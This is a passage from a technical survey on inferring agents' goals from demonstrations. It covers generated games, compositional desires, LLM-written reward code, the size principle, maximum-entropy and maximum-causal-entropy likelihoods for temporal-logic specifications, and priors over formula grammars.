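Fitness is the quantity the search maximised, so high values alone don't show that the games are good. Davidson and colleagues asked 100 new participants to rate 30 human games and 60 generated ones on seven five-point scales. Half of the generated games were "matched", meaning each came from the same cell as a human game, and the other half came from cells with no human game. The researchers used GPT-4 to help translate all the programs, including the human ones, into plain English.

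The table gives differences in estimated ratings for four of the seven scales, in the statistical model's units rather than points on the five-point scale.

| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched | Matched minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

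Human and matched games showed no statistically significant difference on any of the seven scales. Unmatched games did significantly worse on the first three qualities in the table, but not on creativity. In one unmatched game, players had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for each ball that landed there.

The similarity between human and matched games is limited evidence of the model's ability. Raters agreed with one another only weakly, which makes real differences harder to detect, and the 98 human games occupied just 47 of the 2,000 cells. The model did well close to the human examples and worse in the rest of the space. The researchers also dropped the ten least fit unmatched games from the analysis to make the groups more comparable in fitness, so the full gap between unmatched games and the other groups may be larger.

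Raters found games with higher fitness more human-like, more fun and easier to understand, but less creative. The fitness function probably scores typical games higher, which is a drawback for a game designer but may be less of one for an observer who needs to know which goals are common.

The study generates goals but does not infer players' goals from recordings of their play. It uses the recordings to judge what was feasible and to compare games. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a prior for goal inference, but leave that to future work.

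### Inferring desires built from "and", "or" and "then"

In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) had already inferred structured goals from behaviour, using a much smaller language. Its basic goals are places or objects to reach, and its grammar joins them with "and", "or" and "then". For example, someone might want either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. The prior favours shorter expressions.

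Their model turns a desire into behaviour in two stages. It first lists every order of visits that would satisfy the desire, which they call intentions. The breakfast example has three: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, and milk then coffee then scone. The agent chooses an intention I with probability

P(I) ∝ exp(U(I) / τ),

where U is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of travel, and τ sets how often the agent chooses a worse option. It then takes an efficient route. To find the likelihood of a path given a desire, the model adds up the probability of the path over all the intentions.

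Suppose an agent goes to A and then to C, and the opposite order would have been just as easy. "A then C" and "A and C" have the same length, so they have the same prior. An agent that wants "A then C" has to go to A first, but an agent that wants "A and C" would do so only half the time. After one such trip, "A then C" is twice as probable as "A and C". If the agent makes the same trip the next day, it is four times as probable.

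In the experiment, 33 people saw 19 scenarios on a map with three locations. Eight scenarios showed one trip and eleven showed two. For each scenario, participants rated three possible desires from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely"). In the scenario just described, they favoured "A then C" over "A and C", and more strongly after seeing the trip twice.

Overall, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. A simpler model, which gave a likelihood of 1 to every desire that the path satisfied and 0 to the rest, had a correlation of 0.80. Because both models used the same grammar and prior, the gap is evidence that people consider what else an agent with a given desire might have done, but it does not test whether people prefer simple desires. The three options in each scenario were the full model's top three, so the experiment could not reveal a desire that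 people found likely but the model did not rate as likely.

In *Compositional desires as compositional programs*, Velez-Ginorio (2021) defined the language formally, named it Act and added two experiments with 30 participants each. The options now came from the top choices of both the full model and a simpler one. In the first of these experiments, people saw only part of a journey, and the correlations were 0.96 for the full model and 0.50 for an alternative that ignored travel costs. In the second, they inferred the procedure for maintaining a factory from a worker's movements, and the correlations were 0.96 and 0.06. Travel costs are especially informative in the factory task because a worker who takes a long detour to reach machine B before machine A probably has to visit them in that order.

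### Inferring a scored goal

A program that scores attempts can give some points for a near miss or a partial success, so an observer can use these as evidence about the goal. If the goal is yes-or-no, the observer may have to treat a failed attempt as noise. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) tried to infer goals written as scoring programs from attempts to achieve them.

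Participants invented 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. One goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box broken on the way. Participants then recorded at least six attempts at their own goal. A language model drafted the programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

The game allows 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so there are only 36,000 possible shots. For each candidate program, the researchers simulated and scored every shot. They blurred the scores slightly so that shots close to a good one got some credit, then converted the scores into probabilities, with higher-scoring shots more likely. They gave all candidates equal prior probability and inferred the goal that made the player's attempts most probable.

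The method picked the right goal more often than chance for every number of options from two to eight. But it was a weak model of the players. On goals held out from fitting, a typical real shot was only about 2.4 times as probable under the model as under random choice among 36,000 shots (average log-probability −9.61 versus −10.49). The model assumed that players were always trying to score as highly as possible, although some may have been demonstrating a range of outcomes. The method was also always given a list that included the right program, so it did not have to search for one.

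### Reward code from language models

Language models can write candidate programs, which removes the need for a ready-made list. Some systems translate a goal already stated in words into a program, rather than inferring the goal. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) use a language model to write small programs that detect events such as a bounce or a collision in a physics simulation. Given a goal in English, the model combines these detectors into a reward program in a restricted language, and an optimiser looks for actions with a high score.

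Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, recover rewards from demonstrations alone. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model reads some expert demonstrations and writes several Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. An evolutionary search improves these functions. Their fitness depends on how well they give high values to expert states and low values to states from random behaviour. The language model sees a function's code along with states that it scored badly, and rewrites it. The fittest functions survive.
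3. An agent learns to maximise the best function. If needed, its behaviour is added to the negative examples and the search resumes, which helps to expose functions that an agent can satisfy without doing the task.

The researchers tested the method on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world of coloured balls, boxes and doors. Three tasks were new, in case the language model had seen solutions to the others in its training data. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the best functions ranked every expert state in the test data above every negative one. The researchers then trained agents on the functions and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an established method that uses a neural network to learn from demonstrations, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

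| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| All tasks together | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The numbers are success rates. With very few demonstrations, agents trained on GRACE's reward functions usually succeeded almost as often as agents trained on the true reward. In the matching-door task, however, a function that separated the test states perfectly still produced an agent that succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. The function may have encoded the wrong goal, or the right goal in a form that was hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues found the second problem in the two-door task, where agents got stuck until the language model rewrote the function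 to reward partial progress.

The choice of negative examples matters too. In a test on Android phones, the demonstrations showed people using a timer and a stopwatch in the Clock app, and the negative examples came from other apps. A function that only recognised the Clock app could have distinguished the demonstrations from the negative examples, unless the language model used its option to relabel some Clock screens as negative examples.

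GRACE returns the single reward function with the highest fitness, not a Bayesian posterior over alternatives, and the fitness has no penalty for length. The language model acts as a prior because it tends to write some functions more than others, but it gives no explicit probability for any given goal. The functions are Markov rewards, so they can require visits in a certain order only if the state records where the agent has been.

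### What a richer language costs

Programs in a general-purpose language such as Python may never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. An observer who scores thousands of candidates therefore needs a time limit, which also rejects programs that are merely slow. Memery and Subr lower the fitness of slow detectors during their search. The language for the bedroom games avoids the problem because its interpreter stops after stepping through a finite recording. Act has no loops, and its programs always reduce to finite lists of visits.

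There is also no general algorithm for deciding whether two programs express the same goal, even if both always halt. For any program P, we can write a goal program that returns 1 if P halts within as many steps as the trace has, and 0 otherwise. This goal program always halts, and it is equivalent to "always return 0" exactly when P never halts, so a general test for equivalence would solve the halting problem. Without such a test, an observer may unknowingly split one goal's probability among many programs and mistake a less probable goal for the most probable one.

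Even for programs without loops, there may be no general way to tell whether a program can ever award a point. A program that can multiply counts and compare the results could award a point only if the numbers of visits to several places solve some equation. Whether it ever awards that point depends on whether the equation has a whole-number solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

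In smaller languages, one can check whether two goals are equivalent. LTLf formulas can be compared by converting them to DFAs. In Act, it is enough to compare the sequences each goal allows: "A then (B or C)" and "(A then B) or (A then C)" both allow "A, B" and "A, C". Listing the sequences can also reveal unexpected gaps. Velez-Ginorio defines "X and Y" as "(X then Y) or (Y then X)", so "(A and B) and C" allows only four of the six possible orders, because C can never come between A and B. In the ball-launching game, an observer can compare two programs by running both on all 36,000 shots, but programs that agree on one level may differ on another.

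One drawback of a richer language is that it allows more explanations of the same behaviour. A player who throws three balls into a bin and leaves may have wanted to score as many as possible in the time available, at least three, exactly three, or one of each colour. A language without counting or colours could express fewer of these goals. Point values add more possible goals, since a player may take exactly the same shots whether a basket is worth 10 points or 11.

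Even an operator that adds no new meanings can change the hypothesis space. With three objects and only "or" and "then", Act has 3,477 expressions of up to seven symbols. Adding "and" as a single symbol raises this to 11,451, although anything written with "and" can also be written with "or" and "then". "A and C" now takes three symbols instead of seven, so a prior that penalises length gives it a much higher probability.

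Restricting the language reduces the number of such alternatives, but it can also exclude the correct goal. Act has no "not", so an observer using it could never conclude that someone was trying to avoid the printer.

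## Scoring a formula against demonstrations

To compare the goals in a language, an observer needs the likelihood of the demonstrations under each one. Computing it requires a model of the demonstrator, including how often it succeeds and how it chooses among the ways of succeeding. The same demonstrations can favour different goals depending on those assumptions.

### A fixed error rate

The simplest model assumes only that the demonstrator usually succeeds. If the demonstrator fails one time in ten, a trace scores 0.9 under any goal it satisfies and 0.1 under any goal it violates. A single failure counts against the true goal without ruling it out.

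The errand robot's trace a, b, c satisfies all four candidate goals, so it scores 0.9 under each. The posterior therefore equals the prior, no matter how many mornings the robot repeats this trace.

These scores are also not probabilities of traces. The robot produces exactly one of the 27 traces, so their probabilities must add up to one, but under g1 ("visit the office") the scores add up to 19 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 17.9. We correct this by dividing the 0.9 among the 19 traces that achieve g1. Under g4 ("visit all three, in that order"), only one trace achieves the goal, so it gets the whole 0.9, and the goals are no longer tied.

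### The size principle

For now, we ignore failures and assume the demonstrator picks uniformly at random among the k traces that satisfy its goal. Each of these traces then has probability 1/k, and every other trace has probability zero. The trace a, b, c therefore has probability 1/19 under g1, 1/12 under g2, 1/6 under g3 and 1 under g4. If n independent demonstrations all satisfy the goal, their likelihood is (1/k)ⁿ.

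This is the size principle. When two goals both fit the data, each demonstration raises the probability of the one that allows fewer traces relative to the other. If the four goals start with equal priors, the posteriors change as follows.

| Goal | Traces | After one morning | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 19 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| g2 | 12 | 6.4% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| g3 | 6 | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.46% |
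| g4 | 1 | 76.8% | 96.4% | 99.47% |

The size principle comes from research on how people learn concepts. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) credits it to a 1999 work by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and applies it to visual concepts written as programs, where k is the number of different outputs a program can produce. A simpler case is the number game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and guess the rule behind them. In an example from *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), people see 2 and 8, and the principle favours "powers of two" over "even numbers". There are 50 even numbers in the range but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the two examples favour the powers of two by (50/6)², or about 69 to 1.

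*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) points out that the justification for the size principle depends on random sampling. A robot with a fixed habit breaks this assumption. Suppose its goal is only to visit the office, but it always stops at the mail room and the printer on the way. After ten mornings, the size principle favours g4 over g1 by 19¹⁰ to 1, or about six trillion to one, because the calculation treats ten repetitions of one choice as ten independent choices.

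The size principle also assumes that demonstrations contain no mistakes. If the robot's goal is g4 and it once produces b, b, c by accident, the likelihood of g4 is zero from then on.

### Combining strictness with failure

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived a likelihood that rewards strictness and tolerates failure. They start from a demonstrator that achieves its goal φ with probability p. Many distributions over traces have this success rate, and they choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most uncertain one, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the success rate. That distribution has the form

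P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λ φ(ξ)) / Z.

Here ξ is a trace of states and actions, and w(ξ) is the probability that the environment responds to those actions as it does in ξ. φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the goal and 0 if not. λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the goal, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Because φ(ξ) has only two possible values, we can solve for λ and Z. Let W be the total weight w of the traces that satisfy φ, and W′ the total weight of those that violate it. The probabilities must add up to one, and the successful traces must have a total probability of p:

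Z = exp(λ) W + W′

pZ = exp(λ) W.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives W′ = (1 − p)Z. A violating trace therefore has probability (1 − p) · w(ξ)/W′, and a satisfying trace has probability p · w(ξ)/W. The probabilities of all satisfying traces sum to p, and those of all violating traces sum to 1 − p.

The result is easier to use when written in terms of an agent that acts at random. Let r(ξ) be the probability that such an agent produces the trace, and let q be the random satisfaction rate, the probability that it meets the specification. Then

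P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ,

P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if ξ violates φ.

The factor r(ξ) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The comparison then depends only on the demonstrator's success rate and the random satisfaction rate.

An errand robot acting at random produces each of the 27 traces equally often, so a goal with k satisfying traces has q = k/27. With a success rate of 0.9, each satisfying trace has probability 0.9/k and each violating trace has probability 0.1/(27 − k).

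| Goal | Random satisfaction rate | Each satisfying trace | Each violating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 0.0125 |
| g2 | 0.44 | 0.075 | 0.0067 |
| g3 | 0.22 | 0.150 | 0.0048 |
| g4 | 0.04 | 0.900 | 0.0038 |

With a success rate of 1, these become the probabilities from the size principle. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) also shows that λ is the difference between two log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]. Under g1, a satisfying trace is only 3.8 times as probable as a violating one. Under g4 it is 234 times as probable, because random behaviour satisfies g4 once in 27 attempts and a robot has to be much more purposeful to succeed 90% of the time.

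Suppose the observer sees a, b, c one morning and b, b, c the next. The second trace satisfies g1 and violates the other three goals. The pair has a likelihood of (0.9/19)² ≈ 0.0022 under g1 and 0.9 × 0.1/26 ≈ 0.0035 under g4, so g4 is still slightly ahead. If the observer instead assumes a success rate of 99%, the pair is about seven times as likely under g1 as under g4. The two likelihoods are equal at a success rate of about 93%, and two mornings are far too few to tell whether a robot succeeds 90% or 99% of the time.

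Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, suggest fixing this number in advance when there are only a few demonstrations, and using the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy the formula when there are many. Using the fraction gives each formula its own success rate. For the two mornings above, the rate would be 1 for g1 and 0.5 for g4, and g4 would lead by about 3.5 to 1.

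A fixed success rate gives absurd results for goals that almost every trace satisfies. For example, 26 traces satisfy the goal "anything except a, a, a". With a success rate of 0.9, each of those traces has probability 0.9/26 ≈ 0.035, but the violating trace a, a, a has probability 0.1. Seeing the robot violate the goal would therefore count as evidence that it was pursuing that goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as a random agent.

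### Why only the strictest formulas need checking

When the success rate comes from the demonstrations themselves, the log-likelihood of m demonstrations, relative to random behaviour, is

m · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from the random one. It is zero when p equals q and grows as q moves further from p in either direction. Without the requirement to do at least as well as random, any goal would therefore score the same as its opposite. For example, a robot that nearly always visits the office would be as good evidence for "never visit the office" as for "visit the office".

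When the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas, both formulas have the same p. If every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, the first is stricter, and its random satisfaction rate q can't be higher than the second's. The stricter formula therefore scores at least as well, and the observer can skip the looser one without computing its q.

For the errand robot, if every demonstration is a, b, c, the observer only needs to check g4. If the demonstrations also include b, b, c, the observer must check g1 too, because it is the only goal that both traces satisfy. The observer can still skip g2 and g3.

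The saving matters because computing a random satisfaction rate exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on the coloured-tile grid, where a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The robot already had the rules to recharge and to avoid lava, and had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar of past-time formulas produced 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava".

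The researchers first used an automatic logic solver to work out which candidates imply which others. Their algorithm then searched from the strictest formulas to looser ones, computing a random satisfaction rate only when a formula fitted more of the demonstrations than every formula immediately stricter than it. This took about 95 seconds and 172 rate computations, covering about 18% of the candidates. The algorithm returned exactly the intended drying rule.

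The experiment covers one task on one map, and the choice of grammar probably helped. The strictest specification that fits a set of demonstrations contains only those traces. All 930 candidates were too short to list five whole routes. In a language that can list them, the list always scores highest under this likelihood, and Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that relying on the likelihood alone leads to overfitting.

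The same thing happened with the errand robot. Over three steps, g4 allows only the trace that the observer saw, so it was bound to rank first, and it happened to be correct. If the robot's goal had been g1 and it had gone a, a, c, the size principle would have ranked "a, then a, then c" above the true goal by 19 to 1.

### When luck affects the outcome

The maximum-entropy likelihood depends only on whether a trace succeeds, apart from a factor that is the same for every goal. This is reasonable if the agent's actions determine what happens, but not if chance plays a large part.

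Suppose the robot can reach the office by a corridor, which always works, or by a lift, which gets stuck half the time. The candidate goal is "reach the office", with a success rate of 0.9. A robot that chooses between the two routes at random, with equal probability, arrives with probability 0.75. The last column of the table uses a corrected model, explained below.

| What happens | Random robot | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
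|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the corridor and arrives | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Takes the lift and arrives | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Takes the lift and gets stuck | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under maximum entropy, the robot takes the lift on 40% of trips, and the lift works on three quarters of those. No robot can behave like this, because wanting to arrive doesn't make the lift more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces this kind of error to an assumption that the agent has some influence over chance.

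*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example with higher stakes. An agent can reach a reward of 1 by a long, safe path, or try a shortcut that has a 50% chance of ending in a reward of −100. The safe path always has the higher expected return. But the maximum-entropy model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a penalty of only ln 2 (about 0.69). If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut.

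This error can reverse an inference. Suppose the observer sees the robot take the lift and arrive. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is evidence that the robot's goal was to reach the office, since 0.30 is more than 0.25. Under the corrected model, a robot with that goal would probably have taken the corridor, so the same observation is evidence against the goal, since 0.10 is less than 0.25.

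### Maximum causal entropy

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) made this correction for temporal goals. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each of the agent's actions, given only what has happened so far. Ordinary entropy also includes uncertainty in how the environment responds, so maximising it favours places where events are unpredictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) attributes this effect to "bonus entropy" from the environment.

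To find the policy with the highest causal entropy for a given success rate, the observer works backwards from the end of the trace:

- A finished trace has value λ if it satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not.
- An action has value Q, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- A decision point has value V = ln Σ exp(Q), where the sum runs over the available actions.
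- The agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V).

This procedure is a soft Bellman recursion. The formula for V is a smoothed maximum, and replacing it with the true maximum would give the ordinary Bellman recursion for an optimal agent. Raising λ raises the success rate, so a binary search can find the λ that gives the required rate.

In the lift example, the corridor has value λ and the lift has value λ/2. The robot fails only when the lift gets stuck, so to arrive 90% of the time it has to take the lift on 20% of its trips. This requires exp(λ) = 16 and exp(λ/2) = 4, because the corridor then has probability 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses, but the response probabilities are the same for every goal, so they cancel when goals are compared.

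If actions fully determine outcomes, this gives the same likelihoods as the maximum-entropy formula. It also doesn't matter whether success is worth 1 point or 100, because λ adjusts to produce the same success rate.

The recursion can be hard to compute because it may need a separate value for every possible history. With four actions, two possible outcomes for each action and ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ complete histories, or about 1.07 billion.

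Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid most of this work by compressing the tree of histories. They remove any point where the choice makes no difference to success, and merge branches that are identical from there on. For example, once a robot has touched lava, nothing it does can satisfy a goal that forbids touching lava, so all the continuations merge into one failure. The recursion still has to account for the removed choices. Skipping a choice between four equally good actions adds ln 4 to the value, while skipping a chance event adds nothing.

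The result is stored as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a yes-or-no function. If a fixed amount of memory is enough to track the goal, the diagram grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tried the method on an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent had ten steps to recharge without touching lava or recharging while wet. Each action had a 1 in 32 chance of making the agent slip to the left. The observer had six demonstrations, not labeled as successes or failures. In one, the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time.

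The researchers scored eight goals, estimating a separate success rate for each from the demonstrations. Each score is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrations are under that goal than under random behaviour.

| Goal | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Anything at all (random behaviour) | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
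| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores highest despite the failure. Its score of 27 means the demonstrations are about 500 billion times as probable under that task as under random behaviour. The next goal, which leaves out the lava, scores 12 lower, which makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times less probable than under the true task. The diagram for the true task had just 577 nodes.

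"Avoid lava" scores −22 on its own, even though it is part of the true task, probably because an agent that cared only about avoiding lava would have kept further away from it. Under the maximum-entropy model, by contrast, a goal that every demonstration satisfies can never score below zero. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that allowing negative scores gives some protection against overfitting. Although a stricter goal makes the demonstrator's actions look more necessary, it can also make them look more reckless, which lowers the score.

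The researchers chose the eight goals themselves and included the right one, so the experiment tests how well the likelihood ranks goals, not whether a search would find the right one.

They also tested a single failed demonstration, in which a downward wind pushed an agent off course as it tried to reach a charger without touching lava. The observer assumed a success rate of 0.9 over 15 steps. The causal model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of "avoid lava" alone, "recharge" alone or random behaviour. The maximum-entropy model gave relative log-likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task, so it ranked the true task last of the three goals and all three below random behaviour.

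This is because a failed trace scores (1 − p)/(1 − q) relative to random behaviour, which is lowest for the goal with the lowest random satisfaction rate. Among goals that a trace violates, the maximum-entropy model therefore always ranks the strictest one last, however hard the agent was trying to achieve it. The causal model can take into account that the agent was heading for the charger when the wind caught it. But a factor of three is modest evidence, and a prior favouring shorter formulas could easily outweigh it.

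The causal model depends on the observer knowing how chance works in the environment. An observer who didn't know about the wind would have to treat each slip as a choice, and might conclude that the agent was indifferent to lava.

### Counting violations

None of these likelihoods distinguishes a behaviour that nearly satisfies the formula from one that fails completely, but Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost does. It is the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from a behaviour so that the rest satisfies the formula, with later deletions counting for less.

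Without that discounting, and over the robot's three steps alone, the trace a, b, c has a violation cost of 1 for G ¬b ("never go to the printer"), and a, b, b has a cost of 2. A random robot spends a third of its steps at the printer, so its average cost is also 1. Kasenberg and Scheutz subtract the random agent's cost from the demonstrator's, and lower scores are better. The trace a, b, c therefore scores 0, which is no evidence for the goal, while a, c, a scores −1. The demonstrations affect this score because it uses the demonstrator's own behaviour, although Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe it as comparing an optimal agent with a random one.

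Kasenberg and Scheutz tried two versions, one based on the states the demonstrator reached and the other on the actions it took. They compared them in a tiny world with a good state and a bad state. Each attempt to reach the good state had a 1% chance of succeeding, and there was no other way to reach it. The demonstrator's goal was to always be in the good state, so it tried at every step, but it reached that state only once in three demonstrations of ten steps each.

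The state-based score barely separated the true goal from G false, a formula that nothing can satisfy, and the search returned G false in 18 of 20 runs. With the action-based score, the true goal was among the results in all 20 runs because, as in the wind example, the agent's attempts reveal its goal even when they fail. Someone still has to choose between the results, since the method returns every formula that no other formula beats on both score and size. In some runs these included longer formulas with better scores than the true goal, such as "always be in the good state now or at the next step".

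A second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. The intended formula was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search generated this formula, but the method never returned it because "always eventually have a clean room" was shorter and scored slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that some of the simpler formulas describe the behaviour better than the intended one, because they would lead to the same actions. Each run with the action-based score took about nine hours, although the world had only 77 states.

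An observer can't multiply a violation score by a prior or use it to say how much more probable one goal is than another, because the score is not a probability. To allow for small violations within a likelihood, Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests including some chance that the agent fails to notice a forbidden event, such as briefly clipping the edge of a forbidden area. A short violation then lowers the probability of the goal without reducing it nearly to zero.

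### What counts as random behaviour

Both the maximum-entropy likelihood and the violation score compare the demonstrator with an agent that picks actions at random. This can make ordinary habits look like goals. A robot that returns to its charger every night by default satisfies "eventually recharge" whatever its errand was. A random agent might rarely reach the charger, so the observer would take each return as strong evidence of a goal.

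*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) replaces the random agent with a more realistic comparison. It uses demonstrations made without the intended specification to estimate how likely a person is to satisfy a formula unintentionally. It multiplies the probabilities for individual objects to get the probability for a whole arrangement. If each of five cups has a 50% chance of ending up beside a plate anyway, this calculation gives a 1 in 32 chance that all five do. But a person who puts one cup beside a plate will often do the same with the rest, so the true chance could be much higher. The paper acknowledges that this independence assumption may be unrealistic, but reports good results with it in a study with people. Shah and colleagues base their likelihood on the number of clauses in the formula, which avoids estimating a random satisfaction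 rate.

Demonstrators also often take the shortest route. When actions determine outcomes, the maximum-entropy model makes all successful traces equally likely, including those in which the robot wanders before reaching the office. So a robot that goes straight there looks as if it has a stricter goal, such as reaching the office by the second step.

One remedy is to assume that the episode might end at any moment, so the agent is less likely to complete a longer route. Vazquez-Chanlatte shows that this assumption is equivalent to discounting later rewards. An agent that only wants to reach the office then has a reason to hurry, so a direct route no longer suggests a deadline. A detour to the printer becomes stronger evidence that the printer was part of the errand.

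## Giving every formula a prior probability

The likelihood measures how well a goal explains the demonstrations, but Bayes' rule also uses the goal's probability before any are seen. A grammar can generate infinitely many formulas, so nobody can assign each one a probability individually. Probabilities are usually attached to the grammar's rules instead.

### Probabilities for rules

In a probabilistic grammar, every rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules that expand the same symbol add up to one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines the probability of a syntax tree as the product of the probabilities of its rules.

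A small grammar with only "eventually" and "and" is enough for the errand robot:

φ ::= a | b | c | F φ | φ ∧ φ

Suppose each of the five alternatives has probability 0.2. Each unfilled part of the formula then becomes a proposition with probability 0.6, an F with probability 0.2 and an "and" with probability 0.2. To generate F a ∧ F c, we first choose "and", then F followed by a for the left part, and F followed by c for the right. These five choices give a prior of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. Each node of the syntax tree takes one choice, so a formula with n nodes has a prior of 0.2ⁿ.

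| Goal | Formula | Size | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | F c | 2 | 0.04 |
| g2 | F a ∧ F c | 5 | 0.00032 |
| g3 | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 8 | 0.00000256 |
| g4 | F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) | 8 | 0.00000256 |

Before the robot moves, "visit the office" is therefore 15,625 times as probable as "visit all three, in that order". This ratio is a side effect of making five rules equally likely.

### Making the total equal one

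Generating a formula might never finish, because choosing F adds one new part to fill in and choosing "and" adds two. In the grammar above, each choice creates 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 new parts on average, so generation eventually ends, and the average formula has 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 nodes. With a single kind of part, generation is certain to end if each choice creates at most one new part on average, unless every choice creates exactly one.

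Whether random generation from De Giacomo and Vardi's grammar for LTLf always ends can depend on the number of propositions. "Not" and X each create one new part, "and" and U each create two, and a proposition creates none. With three propositions there are seven alternatives, so if all are equally likely, each choice creates an average of 6/7 new parts and generation always ends. With two propositions the average is exactly one, so generation still ends, but the expected size of a formula is infinite. With one proposition the average is 6/5, and the probability s of finishing is the smaller solution of s = (1 + 2s + 2s²)/5, which is 1/2. Half of all attempts therefore run forever, and the priors of the finite formulas add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

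Some grammars have several kinds of part, such as one for whole goals and another for conditions inside them. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives a test for whether generation from such a grammar ends. The test uses a matrix in which each entry is the average number of parts of one kind that a part of a given kind produces. Generation is certain to end if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one in absolute value, and may run forever if it is above one. The test does not cover the case where it is exactly one.

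A total of 0.5 does little harm to the inference itself, because we can double every prior. An infinite total is worse, and it can arise when an observer skips the rule probabilities and simply penalises size. Suppose each formula gets a weight of xⁿ, where n is its number of nodes, and we plan to divide by the total weight T. Every formula is a proposition, an F in front of a formula or two formulas joined by "and", so

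T = 3x + xT + xT²

T = [1 − x − √(1 − 2x − 11x²)] / 2x.

When x is above about 0.224, the expression under the root is negative and T is infinite, because the number of formulas grows quickly with size. This grammar has 3 formulas with one node, 12 with three, 111 with five and 4,917 with eight. For large sizes, each extra node multiplies the number by about 4.46, which is 1/0.224, so the penalty must divide the weight by at least that much per node to keep T finite.

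| Weight per node | Total weight |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | infinite |
| 1/4 | infinite |
| 1/5 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.35 |

With a weight of 1/4, the sum diverges, but a numerical check that stops too early can suggest that it converges. The total for all formulas of a given size falls from 0.75 at one node to 0.065 at thirteen nodes, then rises without limit from fourteen nodes onwards.

Limiting the size of formulas makes their total weight finite, but it can defeat the purpose of penalizing size. With a weight of 1/2 per node and a limit of eight nodes, formulas with seven or eight nodes get two thirds of the probability. A given short formula is still more probable than a given long one, but the observer expects the goal to be about as long as the limit allows.

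When the weights have a finite total, some probabilistic grammar always gives the same prior, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* shows how to convert the weights. For a weight of 1/10 per node, the converted grammar chooses a proposition 87% of the time, F 10% of the time and "and" about 3% of the time. In this form, the penalty looks much more severe than "a factor of ten per node" might suggest.

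### Description length

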